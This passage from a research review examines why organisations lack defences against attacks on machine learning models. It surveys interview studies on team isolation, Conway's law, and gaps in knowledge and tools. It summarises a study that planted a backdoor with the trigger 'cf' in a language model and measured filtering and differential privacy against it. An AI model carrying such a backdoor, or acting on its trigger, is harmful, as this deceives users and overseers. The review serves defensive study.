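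The result can depend on details that the second team may not know. The researchers made the smallest model forget certain private facts. This raised the success rate of harmful prompts from 46.7% to 51.0% when the model's earlier safety training had used pairs of good and bad answers, but lowered it from 29.5% to 25.9% when that training had been adversarial. The order of the defences matters too. Another method of forgetting reversed 31% of the benefit of the answer-pair training when it came second, but when it came first, neither the forgetting nor the safety training became less effective.

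Meng and colleagues also tested a remedy that penalises changes to the model's internal values when they oppose those made by the first defence. In six cases of conflict, the penalty eliminated the loss or turned it into a gain, while the second defence kept at least 96.9% of its effect. Calculating the penalty requires copies of the model from before and after the first defence, and examples of the risk it targets. If separate teams handle the two defences, the first team would have to keep these and give them to the second.

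### Defences that add up

Adversarial training and watermarking can work together if the deployment team puts the watermark in the model's answers rather than in the training data. The team gives deliberately wrong answers to a small share of queries, and anyone who trains a copy on the answers also copies these mistakes. Duddu and colleagues combined this method with adversarial training and found that each defence worked at least as well as it did alone. On FashionMNIST, the copy reproduced 100% of the watermark answers, and the original model classified 80.4% of altered images correctly.

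The combination works because the second defence changes the answers users receive without changing the model. However, the researchers altered 0.2% of answers. At that rate, a bank that scored a million transfers a day would deliberately get 2,000 of them wrong. The watermark also appears only in copies made from the answers, so it would not help to identify a stolen model file.

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users and reached a similar view. They found it more practical to leave a model unchanged and add separate defences than to build in protection through adversarial training, because engineers could update the defences quickly when a new attack appeared. Layers could also fail together, because some models acted on the output of others. If the first model let an invalid input through,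 the later ones processed it too.

Even if two defences don't weaken each other, they still need to miss different attacks. If each of two checks misses 20% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of attacks get past both (0.2 × 0.2), but if both miss the same attacks, 20% still get through. The 4% figure is optimistic when attackers can practise, because they will look for inputs that both checks miss.

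In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) planted a backdoor in a 3-billion-parameter language model that sorts sentences into two classes, using the meaningless string "cf" as the trigger. To defend against it, they filtered both the training data and the inputs to the finished model, using another language model to find and delete words that looked out of place. With 67 or more poisoned records among 67,349, the attack worked at least 98% of the time without the filter and about 8% of the time with it. Accuracy fell by roughly two percentage points. But a trigger made of ordinary words would probably get past the filter at both stages, because the words would not look out of place.

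The researchers also tried differential privacy against the same backdoor, although its purpose is to protect the training data. It worked well against a few poisoned records but hardly at all against many. With 3,367 poisoned records, the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time even at ε = 1, a strict setting. This decline is expected in theory, because a single record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, but k records can change it by up to e^(kε). At ε = 1 and 67 records, that factor is about 10^29, which is too large to guarantee anything in practice. The protection measured at 67 records might therefore not hold against a cleverer attack.

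Their figures nevertheless suggest how a data team and a model team could help each other. Suppose that an attacker plants 673 records and the data team's checks remove nine tenths of them, leaving 67. The attack would then succeed at these rates:

| | All 673 records remain | 67 records remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.95% | 98.9% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 50.2% | 2.0% |

Nobody tested this combination directly, and the calculation assumes that the remaining records are no more effective than 67 records planted on their own. If that assumption holds, the data team's checks alone would lower the attack's success by about one percentage point, and the team might well abandon them as useless. The model team, testing alone, would find that differential privacy stopped only half of the attacks and lowered accuracy by more than six points. The two defences together would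 stop 98% of the attacks.

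## How isolated are the teams, according to the people who work in them?

The experiments on conflicting defences do not show how often real teams work without knowing what the others have done. The most direct evidence on this comes from Mink and colleagues. They asked 21 people who build machine learning models, or prepare data for them, why their companies had so few defences against attacks.

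### How the interviews worked

Mink and colleagues recruited participants on the freelancing website Upwork, where they offered the interview as a 90-minute job that paid $89. Applicants had to be English-speaking adults who had spent at least a year developing predictive models, or gathering data for them, in a company. The advertisement did not mention security or privacy, so it should not have attracted mainly people who already cared about the subject. The researchers invited 23 applicants and dropped two who lacked the required experience. One of the 21 valid interviews was a trial run with a practitioner they already knew.

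Eleven participants were data scientists or analysts, and the other ten were engineers of various kinds, including an intern. They had 1 to 14 years of experience, and their projects ranged from sales forecasts to military intelligence. Their average age was 27, and 17 of the 21 were men.

The interviews lasted 80 minutes on average and had four parts. Participants first described their training and how they kept up with their field, then their current project and how their team was organised. The interviewers did not mention security in these two parts, to see whether participants would raise it themselves. They then asked about security in general, and finally about AML. They asked what participants already knew about AML before defining it, so that they could tell existing knowledge from a quick reaction to the definition.

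Two researchers independently labelled the topics in each transcript and settled their disagreements, most of which came from remarks that one of them had missed. A second round of reading produced the themes. Mink and colleagues stopped interviewing when further interviews added no new themes.

### What the participants knew and did about attacks

Nearly half of the 21 participants did not know about adversarial machine learning, and 20 had never implemented a defence against it. None monitored a model for attacks, and only one had tested a model for vulnerability to them before release.

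The others tested their models, but for different faults. They measured accuracy, precision and recall, and some tried unusual inputs such as negative numbers or very long sentences. One data scientist asked colleagues to feed a new model anything they liked and promised a treat to whoever broke it. One engineer's team regularly compared its current data with data from a month earlier. Such a comparison might expose a crude poisoning attack by accident, but would probably miss 300 ordinary-looking rows among 500,000.

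### What they said about other teams

The paper identifies its participants only by number, job and field. Five of them describe a lack of contact in their own words:

| Job | Experience | What the person reported |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer at a data science contractor | 2 years | Did not know what other teams were doing |
| Engineer classifying oil and gas reserves | 2 years | Usually took no part in gathering the data |
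| Data scientist summarising clients' contracts | 2 years | Was unsure whether the data engineers took any security measures |
| Engineer collecting data for a media company and a defence contractor | 2 years | Knew little about the models that others would build with the data |
| Data scientist and manager in banking | 7 years | Had never worked on a project with the security team |

These accounts vary in strength as evidence of isolation. The engineer at the contractor was the most direct: "We also don't know what other teams are doing." The remark about oil and gas data shows only that someone else gathered the data, which is a normal division of labour and doesn't rule out regular conversations. Two accounts matter most for defence. The data scientist who was unsure about protection could not judge whether the training data were trustworthy, and the engineer who knew little about the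 models could not judge which errors in the data would do the most harm.

The data scientist was also one of the participants who trusted their data because it was internal. This person received data from a client and went straight on to training. Since the data came from another company, "internal" seems to have meant little more than that it arrived through an approved channel. The gap here was also between two firms, so better contact among teams within one of them would not have closed it.

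The manager in banking described the security team as "relatively isolated" and said that the two teams lived in different worlds. The organisation's clients could query its models, which had been trained on sensitive financial data, and receive the outputs. The manager nevertheless worried little about attacks, expecting the security team to be the first line of defence. This confidence was misplaced, because a client with permission to query a model can carry out an inference attack without breaking into anything. The manager had also never worked with the security team, and so was in a poor position to know whether it protected the models at all.

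In the slides for their conference talk, Mink and colleagues describe security teams as further removed from the pipeline teams than those teams were from one another. The manager's remark is the only quotation they give to support this. The slides also attribute one quotation about evasion to a different participant than the paper does, so conclusions that combine several remarks by one person, such as those in the account of the bank, need some caution.

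Some participants did have contact with security teams, which inspected their systems and tested whether an intruder could break into the infrastructure, though these tests did not cover attacks on the model itself. Many companies also held events where teams met, such as programming competitions and lunchtime talks. No participant reported that AML had come up at these events or that anyone from a security team had taken part. One engineer's company used the lunchtime talks to introduce teams to unfamiliar ideas, but the engineer could not recall any related to security. So at least some of these teams were in contact but did not discuss attacks on models, which is a narrower problem than isolation and probably easier to fix.

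### Responsibility and other barriers

Participants often did not know whose job it was to protect a model. "There's no person as such, responsible for the security," one data scientist said. Only one participant reported that their company had a team dedicated to adversarial machine learning.

Some people took on some of the work anyway. A software engineer removed private information from a data set although nobody had asked for it, and others spoke of personal concern or a code of honour. Several more did only what the company assigned them. When the interviewers asked about defences, some participants said the task belonged to someone else, but they disagreed about whom. An engineer named the security programmer, a data scientist the web developers, and an analyst the security or IT staff. The software engineer who had removed the private information thought the company's owner would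 be responsible for a breach. None of them considered whether the person they named knew anything about machine learning.

Mink and colleagues found four other barriers, which would remain even if every team talked to every other:

- **Knowledge.** Company training covered passwords and phishing but not attacks on models. Three participants had met AML in university courses. Each could name a threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. Others had heard of it only by chance, for instance in a podcast.
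- **Time.** Projects ran to short deadlines. "There is no time nor energy to develop security defenses," one engineer said.
- **Cost.** A data scientist in defence intelligence estimated that adequate protection would take three or four very expensive specialists, and millions of dollars a year in total.
- **Accuracy.** An analyst said that a bank would not accept a defence that made its model less accurate, because errors cost it money. An engineer thought that customers would accept some loss if the threat could otherwise ruin the project.

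The participants also lacked tools. Many said they would look for a ready-made defence in the software libraries or cloud services they already used, but none knew of one. Free toolkits existed at the time, so part of the problem was that the participants hadn't heard of them. People usually learned about new techniques from colleagues, and only the data scientist in defence intelligence had colleagues who specialised in machine learning security.

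### How much weight the study can bear

Mink and colleagues studied which obstacles exist, not how common they are. They quote four people on isolation within the pipeline but do not say how many of the 21 participants were isolated. If the participants had been a random sample and a quarter of all practitioners were isolated, the chance of finding at least four isolated people would be about 81%. If nine tenths were isolated, it would be almost 100%. Four accounts are therefore consistent with isolation affecting either a minority of practitioners or nearly all of them.

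The finding that nobody monitored for attacks is more informative, but some practitioners elsewhere may still do so. If 10% of practitioners monitored their models for attacks, a random sample of 21 would include none of them about 11% of the time (0.9^21). The real sample was not random, so any such estimate is less certain.

Recruitment through Upwork is a particular problem for the finding on isolation. Twelve participants had full-time jobs and one worked part-time. Of the other eight, three were freelancers or self-employed, two were looking for work and three were students. Some of these eight may have described a short contract or a job they had already left. A freelancer who trains one model for a company has little reason to meet its data engineers, and would appear isolated even if the permanent staff talked to each other every day. The paper does not link employment status to individual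 participants, so readers cannot check whether the accounts of isolation came mainly from freelancers and others on short contracts.

Experience may also affect how isolated people think their teams are. All four people quoted on isolation within the pipeline had worked in the field for two years, although only five of the 21 participants had exactly that much experience. The paper does not discuss this pattern, which may be a coincidence. But junior staff often miss the meetings where team leaders exchange information, so a junior engineer who knows little about other teams is weak evidence that the teams have no contact.

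Mink and colleagues also interviewed individuals rather than whole teams, and none of the interviewees worked in security, so the interviews gave only one side of each relationship. The bank's security team might have said that it reviewed every model before release, or that nobody had told it the models existed. To settle such questions, researchers would have to interview the data, model, deployment and security teams of the same company and compare their answers.

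Some of the results concern a single participant, who may not be the same person each time. The data scientist in defence intelligence was the only one who recalled a task that explicitly included AML, and the only one with specialist colleagues. The paper does not identify the participant who had tested a model for attacks, the one who had implemented a defence or the one whose company had a dedicated team. If all of these were the data scientist, the other 20 participants had no experience of any such practice. If they were three other people, some form of protection had reached four of the 21 participants, in more than one industry.

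Other research supports the results on knowledge. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier interview studies. One covered 28 organisations and found that most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their models. The other had 72 participants and found low awareness of threats to security and privacy. Neither summary mentions contact between teams, so the finding on isolation still rests on a handful of accounts. The interviews also did not compare isolated teams with well-connected ones, so they cannot show whether more contact would have led to better defences.

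### Studies since 2023

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the finding that data, model and security teams lack contact about attacks, though several have looked at related gaps between teams.

The closest evidence on isolation comes from *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025), which is based on hour-long interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. All worked for organisations that used AI in their core business. Ten raised communication gaps and siloed departments that kept information to themselves. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and eight raised both problems. Compliance staff, who check that a company follows laws and standards, often had little connection with the departments that ran the systems. Those departments tended to see compliance as paperwork that someone else should do, much as some practitioners in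 the 2023 study wanted someone else to handle defence.

Silos came up in ten of the 15 interviews, but that proportion is not a measure of how common isolation is. McCormack and colleagues chose participants from their own professional networks, and the interviews concerned trustworthy AI in general, including fairness and regulation. They did not interview any machine learning engineers. Silos came up with five of the six people in jobs such as marketing, customer support and product design, and with five of the nine who worked in data analysis, IT infrastructure or cyber security. These numbers are too small to show a real difference between the groups, but half of the ten came from the first group, so the total is weaker evidence about the teams in a machine learning pipeline than it first appears.

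Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 practitioners at a global semiconductor company for *Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams*. They identified 16 recurring problems, of which unclear roles and responsibilities were the most critical. The company's data scientists, software engineers and physicists depend heavily on one another. They check intermediate results together and negotiate each model's introduction in stages rather than handing it over once. Responsibilities were unclear despite this close contact, so regular contact alone may not settle who should do what. The study covers one company and does not examine attacks.

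Azamnouri and colleagues also describe a larger 2022 study, in which Nahar and colleagues conducted 45 interviews across 28 organisations. It found problems with communication, documentation, engineering and process in teams that built products with machine learning. Communication suffered because data scientists and engineers worked from different assumptions and used different terms. The practitioners' accounts in the 2023 study are more plausible because researchers who were not asking about security also found gaps between similar teams. But data scientists and engineers can misunderstand each other about a product's requirements and still warn each other about suspicious data.

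Testers who attack their own organisation's AI systems can also be cut off from the people who build those systems. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did or oversaw this kind of testing, called red teaming, on generative AI. Eleven said that testing began only after the software had been built, and four said that it sometimes began just before public release. By then, fixing a serious problem could be expensive. One tester described a team that got into the system behind a weather prediction service and paused its sensors. Managers eventually ordered the team to stop because, the tester said, they wanted the defenders to win.

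Here the teams did communicate, but the organisation did not welcome what the testers had to say. Ren and colleagues also report one participant's view that close contact has a drawback, because testers who know how developers trained a model look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. The participant was a university researcher, so the remark may not reflect experience inside a company. Most of the testing in the study concerned harmful or false output rather than poisoned data or stolen models.

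Surveys of formal responsibility give a more favourable picture. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, carried out one with Google Cloud, described in the press release *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025). According to SecurityBrief UK, security teams lead the work on AI safeguards in 53% of the organisations surveyed. But a security team can lead this work on paper without ever meeting the model team, and the manager in banking was relying on such an arrangement. In the opinion of a TechTarget commentator writing from the security side, most security teams are "well out of the loop" on model development.

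The absence of security staff from model development matters more if they are the people most likely to worry about attacks. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with education or work experience in security were more likely to be concerned about adversarial machine learning, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.035. A p-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if no real link exists. The researchers ran six such tests, and neither result would meet the threshold of about 0.008 set by a common correction for multiple tests. They found no significant link between concern and a background in machine learning, but ten of the 12 had worked in that field, which left only two people for comparison. They recruited some participants at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, so the survey is older than its publication date suggests. The survey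 did not measure whether participants talked to other teams.

The strongest sign of change comes from companies that build AI agents for software development. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 practitioners from 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 more. They found that the boundaries between roles were shrinking. Working software had become easy to produce, and the job combined research on models with the engineering needed to run them. The study identified five changes, including the shrinking boundaries, and at least 71% of survey respondents agreed with each. When the same person adapts a model and puts it into service, there is no handover in which information can be lost.

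This does not contradict the 2023 study, because the two groups were so different. Fifteen of the 20 people whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed worked for large technology companies, and none had a security role. Their study was not about attacks. It also found that coordination became a more visible part of the work as writing code took less time. Practitioners described another gap, between the teams that build agents and the outside providers whose models many agents run on. A provider's update can change an agent's behaviour even when the team that built the agent has changed nothing, and the people who run the agent may learn of the update only when the agent starts to behave differently.

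## Why do the teams become separated?

The fullest account of the causes comes from research that was not about attacks. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) examines how data scientists and software engineers work together on products that contain a machine learning model. The researchers spoke to 45 practitioners in 28 organisations, and Azamnouri and colleagues summarise the study under its later publication date, 2022. Twenty-eight of the 45 had at least five years' experience, so inexperience is unlikely to explain most of the gaps they describe. None were dedicated data experts, so the complaints about data come mainly from the people who received it.

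### Where the data come from

Nahar and colleagues found three arrangements for supplying a model team with data. Three organisations each used two of them, so the counts below add up to 31. The study did not examine attacks, so the questions that would go unanswered under each arrangement are inferred from who had contact with whom.

In seven organisations, the product team, which builds the software around the model, provided the data and handled every question about it, even when the data came from a separate data team. One data scientist, who received a spreadsheet with only 50 rows, wanted a week or two with someone who knew the data, because without constant contact "you misinterpreted some things and you build on it". If this data scientist's model team found a suspicious group of labels, it would probably want to know who had entered them. It could ask only the product team, which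 might not know.

Eleven organisations relied on external data. Five of them used public data sets, where a model team may have nobody to ask about who could have changed the files before the download. The other six hired a company to collect or label data and could set expectations, but these were often vague. One product manager gave several labelling companies the same specification and got widely differing labels. In such a project, it would be hard to tell whether a strange label came from an unclear instruction or from someone trying to corrupt the model.

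Thirteen organisations used in-house data, often from databases that several teams shared. They included the two whose work most resembles the bank's, a large technology company that detected scams and another that detected fraud. A researcher at the first company said that rows had as many as 10,000 features, which nobody could keep track of, and that other teams "just dump features there". The data scientist at the second company had trouble finding a team that could explain the data. If either of them had found 300 unusual rows, their first difficulty would have been finding out whom to ask.

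### Who puts the model into use

Deployment arrangements also varied. An API (application programming interface) is a fixed way for one program to send requests to another. The last column of the table is again inference.

| Arrangement | Organisations | Who runs the model | Question that might have nobody to answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model code | 4 | The product team, sometimes after rewriting the code | Do earlier tests against attacks still hold for the rewritten version? |
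| Model as an API | 18 | Usually the model team, while the product team sends inputs and uses the answers | Which inputs can an outsider choose, and does this series of requests look like an attack? |
| All in one team | 5 | The people who also build the model and the product | Has anyone who knows about security looked at this? |
| Separate deployment team | 1 | The deployment team | What did the model team assume about the users? |

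Only one organisation, a start-up, had a separate deployment team. In most of these organisations the model team deployed the model, so the division into data, model and deployment teams is a simplification. The more common division was between the people who built the model and those who owned the data. Disagreements about training data were also the most frequent source of frustration in the interviews.

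Combining model and product work in one team removes a handover but may leave the team short of skills. The fraud detection team handled both and consisted only of data scientists. Sharing a team also does not guarantee contact. In an eight-person team that built a health product, the only data scientist felt somewhat isolated.

### What keeps them apart

Model teams often had little bargaining power when they needed data from other teams. A data scientist who forecast warehouse stock asked another team for data, but that team refused because it was hard to show that the project would increase profits. A request for help with a defence would probably be even harder to justify, since it is difficult to show that a defence has prevented a theft. Model teams that could hire their own data collectors were noticeably more satisfied.

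Even those teams tended to pass on their expectations by word of mouth. A participant in a crop analysis project said the data collectors did not always get an overview of the project, and did not always understand it when they did. Collectors who don't know what a model is for can't judge which errors would be dangerous.

Teams that owned data also changed the format or meaning of columns without notice, and the model teams that relied on them found out afterwards. This makes poisoning harder to recognise, because a strange batch of records looks like one more unannounced change. In the earlier calculation, three independent warning signs raised the chance of poisoning from 1% to 95%. If routine changes made each sign appear in 30% of clean cases instead of 5%, the same three signs would raise it only to about 7%.

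Differences in vocabulary also caused misunderstandings. Data scientists used "performance" to mean prediction accuracy, while many software engineers took it to mean response time. Azamnouri and colleagues describe a similar split at a large technology company, where technical staff judged a model's quality by statistical measures and product managers judged it by its usefulness to customers. "Robust" could easily cause the same trouble in security. A model team might use it to mean that the model copes with missing values, while a security team might take it to mean that the model withstands an attacker.

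Many data scientists worked alone until they had to integrate the model into the product. At a food recommendation company, the product and model teams had different assumptions about the model's inputs. They identified the problem only late in the project, after a lot of discussion. Mistakes like this are eventually noticed because the product doesn't work properly. A backdoor causes no such failure, so integration would not force the teams to discuss it.

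After release, the model team often no longer knew how the model was behaving. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any telemetry, which is automatically recorded information about a product in use. The product or operations team owned this data, and the model team could not always see it. Four participants depended on the product team to tell them about problems, while others said that product and operations staff did not always know enough data science to give useful feedback. Some established software companies left testing of the whole product to a quality assurance team that had never tested machine learning. Wu (2024), in *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software*, interviewed 11 practitioners from nine companies and also found that responsibility for testing the whole system was unclear.

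Security rules were themselves a barrier. Six participants from four organisations said that security or privacy concerns had limited their access to data, especially when another organisation owned the data. These concerns led to long negotiations and sometimes a ban on cloud services. Such rules reduce the number of people who can leak or alter the data, but they may also prevent the model team from examining the original records behind a suspicious label. Model teams commonly received requirements for data security and privacy, but Nahar and colleagues rarely heard of requirements for any other quality except accuracy. For many of these teams, security probably meant keeping data confidential rather than making a model hard to attack.

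Managers and other leaders describe similar problems. In *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software*, which first appeared in 2023, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) analysed 66 hours of talks from an online community of MLOps practitioners, dating from April 2020 to May 2022. The speakers, most of them in leading positions, described organisational silos, poor communication and a lack of leadership. Better tools could ease the symptoms, but the causes too often lay in the organisation. One speaker described weeks of meetings and emails to help a colleague load a finished model, and all of it had to be repeated for the next version.

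The researchers chose talks in which social and organisational problems came up, so their sample can't show that these problems matter more than technical ones. They also found that more conversation is not always better. Teams without documentation or a clear process had to meet about every detail of every new version, which delayed releases.

### Conway's law

Some separation follows from the way people design large systems. Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, argued that a system's structure copies the communication structure of the organisation that designs it. Two parts of a system can work together only if their designers have agreed on an interface, the form in which the parts exchange information, so groups that never negotiate will design parts that aren't connected. In Conway's example, a research organisation assigned five people to one compiler (a program that translates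 code for a computer) and three to another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

Dividing the work this way saves a lot of effort. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 30 people who all had to keep in touch would need 435 connections. Three teams of ten have 45 pairs each, or 135 in total, and if one link between each two teams is enough, three more connections bring the total to 138. Each team needs to know only its own part and the agreed interfaces. Software engineers call this information hiding, and it lets teams work at the same time without consulting one another about every decision.

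Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, reviewed 142 studies of whether the structure of organisations matches that of their systems. Of the descriptive studies of firms and industries, 70% strongly supported the idea, 22% partly supported it and 8% did not support it. The pattern is common but not universal. In open collaborative projects, most of which produced software, 56% of the descriptive studies did not support it. Colfer and Baldwin attribute the difference to digital tools that let people coordinate in new ways. The influence can run in either direction. A bank may have separate data and model teams because its system has separate data and model stages, or it may have built separate stages because the teams were already separate.

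### What the interface leaves out

An interface works well when it contains everything one team needs to know about another's work. The bank's data team and model team could agree that each transfer has a positive amount, a valid account number, a time and a label of 0 or 1. A program could check this automatically, but the contractor's 300 invented transfers would pass.

A more detailed format would not solve the problem. Two training tables could be identical in every cell even if the bank's investigators had examined and cleared the 300 transfers in one, while the contractor had made them up in the other. Any check that uses only the table must give the same result for both. The tables differ in their provenance, the record of where the data came from and who has changed them. Information hiding keeps this kind of detail inside the data team.

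The teams could add a column that names the source of each row. This would help the model team retrain without one source at a time, but all 300 rows would carry the name of an approved labeller. Someone would still have to know that a labeller was not supposed to add new transfers, and the data team has that knowledge. Nahar and colleagues recommend written agreements as one remedy, but they found that teams seldom wrote down even ordinary expectations about the quantity and quality of data.

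The interface between the model and the product has a similar gap. It can specify the type of each input and how quickly the model must respond, but it usually won't specify which inputs a thief can choose or how many outputs they would need to copy the model.

Colfer and Baldwin use the term "latent interdependency" for a connection that a system's designers have overlooked, and warn that a system divided too early may fail because of one. The bank's model, for example, depends on who can write to the training table, even though no program passes that information along. In industries where technology changes quickly, they recommend that people know about more of the system than the part they work on. Companies that assemble aircraft or other complex products from suppliers' parts, for instance, need to understand parts they don't make. The evidence for this advice concerns business performance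 and innovation. The advice seems to apply to security as well, but the review did not test that.

### Have newer ways of working removed the boundaries?

The 20 practitioners interviewed for *ML DevOps Adoption in Practice* (2025) still regarded the gap between data scientists and the teams that run software as a major hurdle, even though MLOps should make handovers easier by automating much of the work between training and release. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews, workshops and surveys in a Swedish group of companies, public agencies and research institutes. It reports that separate departments may still hold data that people know of only by word of mouth. Someone looking for a data set has to ask several people and often doesn't find it. The paper does not say how many of the organisations had this problem.

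According to Jönsson and colleagues, most MLOps frameworks end once a model is in service and under technical monitoring. These frameworks leave out how people use the model's answers, which is where the bank would first notice the thefts. Job titles can also cause confusion. In the Swedish group, "data scientist" could mean an analyst who prepares statistics for managers, someone who trains models for use in products, or a specialist who also understands how such systems fail. A security team that asked "the data scientist" about poisoning might be asking someone who had never put a model into service.

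Automation probably has mixed effects on defence. Jönsson and colleagues use a Microsoft scale that runs from entirely manual work at level 0 to full automation at level 4. At level 3, a team can trace a released model back through its training, which would help the bank find every version trained on the contractor's rows. At level 4, the system retrains the model continuously. Poisoned records from live traffic could then enter a new model without anyone looking at them if the automatic checks missed them.

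With large language models, some of the teams now work for different organisations. *Large Language Models as Software Components* (2024) examined a sample of applications, most of which used a model that a supplier ran as a service. In this arrangement, the supplier employs the data and model teams, and the customer has access only to an API. The customer therefore can't search the training data for poison or inspect the model's internal values, which some backdoor defences require. However, a large supplier may have security specialists that the customer couldn't afford.

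The people who evaluate such a product may also have had no part in training the model. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners who built on existing models without changing them. Three were data scientists, four were designers and two worked in marketing. The study sought a mix of professions, so these numbers don't show who usually does the work, but some people responsible for evaluating a model clearly come from fields where they would be unlikely to learn about attacks on it.

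A company that buys a model still has boundaries between its own teams. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner et al., 2024) reports on 26 interviews and a survey of teams at Microsoft that built language models into products. About 43% of survey respondents reported problems with the infrastructure for evaluating models. One engineer said that another team owned this infrastructure and nobody on the engineer's own team fully understood it, so when two weeks of data went missing, they had to find someone to ask. About 40% had difficulty evaluating a product after switching to a different model, and one manager said that the team then had to go through everything again. Fewer than 3% of the people invited answered the survey, so these percentages may not represent the whole company.

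The evidence on coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's behalf, is less direct. Lyu and colleagues found that roles were merging in teams that build these agents, and the same could happen in teams that use them. A data scientist could have an agent write the deployment code instead of handing the model to an engineer. The data scientist would then understand both stages better, but the project would lose a second person who might have asked who could send inputs to the model. The boundary around the data would be harder to remove. In minutes, an agent can write a program that reads a shared database, but it can't recover a row's history if nobody recorded it.

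## Is isolation the main reason that defences are missing?

Isolation is probably not the main reason that defences are missing. In the one study that questioned both developers and security staff, most organisations had no working knowledge of attacks on models, so their teams would have had little to tell each other even with better contact. Many practitioners also doubt that anyone would attack them. Isolation seems to matter more once somebody in the organisation understands the threat. This ranking is an inference, because no study appears to have measured contact between teams alongside the other possible causes.

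### Knowledge and tools

In *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their models. They said they lacked the right tools and wanted guidance. Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it.

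In the other 23 organisations, the developer and the security specialist might not have learned how a backdoor works even if they had met every day. They might have exchanged useful facts, such as who could edit the training data, but neither would have known why they mattered.

General expertise in security was not enough to ensure that organisations defended their models. Ten of the organisations were cybersecurity companies. The three that gave no usable answer were all government bodies, so at least seven of the ten cybersecurity companies did not secure their own models. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, already resisted attacks. Kumar and colleagues suggest that analysts who were used to ordinary software expected large companies to have tested their libraries thoroughly. Some organisations that rented models from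 a cloud provider expected the provider to defend them.

Some of the results point towards isolation. Security analysts could not see how machine learning systems operated, and the researchers call these systems "illegible" to them. But the researchers propose a largely technical remedy, in which developers would log important events in a form that the security team's existing monitoring software can read. A missing tool can thus keep two teams apart, so it is hard to say whether the cause is isolation or a lack of tools.

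In some of the organisations, the developer and the security specialist belonged to the same team or were the same person. Comparing these organisations with the rest would have been a fairly direct test of whether isolation explains the missing defences. The researchers did not report such a comparison, and it could have shown little because only three organisations secured their models.

The interviews are more than six years old, and better material has appeared since. Kumar and colleagues asked for a public catalogue of attacks, and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has published one called ATLAS. The NIST taxonomy now gives security and model teams a common set of terms. It is unclear whether practitioners know more as a result. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still describes their awareness as generally low and attributes this to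 a lack of university teaching on the subject, but it relies on older studies for both points.

### Confusion with ordinary security

People who have heard of attacks on models may still misunderstand them. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and asked them to draw their pipelines and mark where an attacker could strike. Nine of the 14 who gave details of their background had a doctorate, and 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning.

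Many of them nevertheless described attacks on models as break-ins. One participant thought that an evasion attack would require access keys. Another thought that finding out what was in the training data would require logging in to the company's computers. A third took "backdoor" to mean malicious code in a software library, and a fourth assumed that poisoning the data would require getting through Google's cloud infrastructure, although the product's users supplied data themselves. A company that holds these beliefs will focus on passwords and access control, and may think it has dealt with the problem.

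The two participants who mentioned access keys and logging in were from the same company. Contact between them would not have corrected the mistake, and might have made each more confident in it.

The small size of many of the companies is also evidence against isolation as the main cause. Nine of the 15 participants worked in companies with fewer than 50 employees, four of them in companies with fewer than ten. People in companies this small almost inevitably have contact with each other. Bieringer and colleagues did not compare understanding by company size, but the confusion was common among the participants, and separate departments can't have been the usual reason for it. Even so, four of the 15 placed responsibility for attacks on models elsewhere. One called it a matter for "the other teams", and another thought the weak point was the client.

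Companies can also have defences without being aware of them. Thirteen participants mentioned an ordinary security measure, such as encryption or passwords, and eight mentioned something that would make an attack on a model harder, though they often used it for other reasons. One participant's team retrained its model on examples the model was uncertain about, to improve accuracy. Others had people check the model's output without thinking of this as a defence. Counting only deliberate defences therefore understates how much protection these companies had. But protection that nobody recognises is easy to lose, since a manager who wants to save money might remove a human check without asking what else it prevents.

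The interviews took place before large language models were in common use. Practitioners may now be confused in different ways, because many use models that other companies trained and so have less reason to think about training data.

### Is the threat worth the effort?

Practitioners may understand an attack and still decide not to defend against it. Seven of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability. One worked in medicine and couldn't see what anyone would gain by fooling the model. Another knew that users could upload unsuitable images to the company's service but had seen little of this, so was not concerned about poisoning.

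Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, tested this explanation with a survey of 139 practitioners. Participants said how many protective measures their organisation had, from none to seven, including documentation, plans for failures and procedures for responding to incidents. The researchers then looked for characteristics that went with a higher number:

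| Characteristic | p-value | Linked to the number of measures? |
|---|---|---|
| The participant had seen someone get around an AI system | 0.012 | Yes |
| The participant expected an attack within 12 months | 0.013 | Yes |
| The organisation had more experience of running models | 0.004 | Yes |
| The participant claimed knowledge of AML | 0.0024 | Yes |
| The organisation was larger | Not significant | No |

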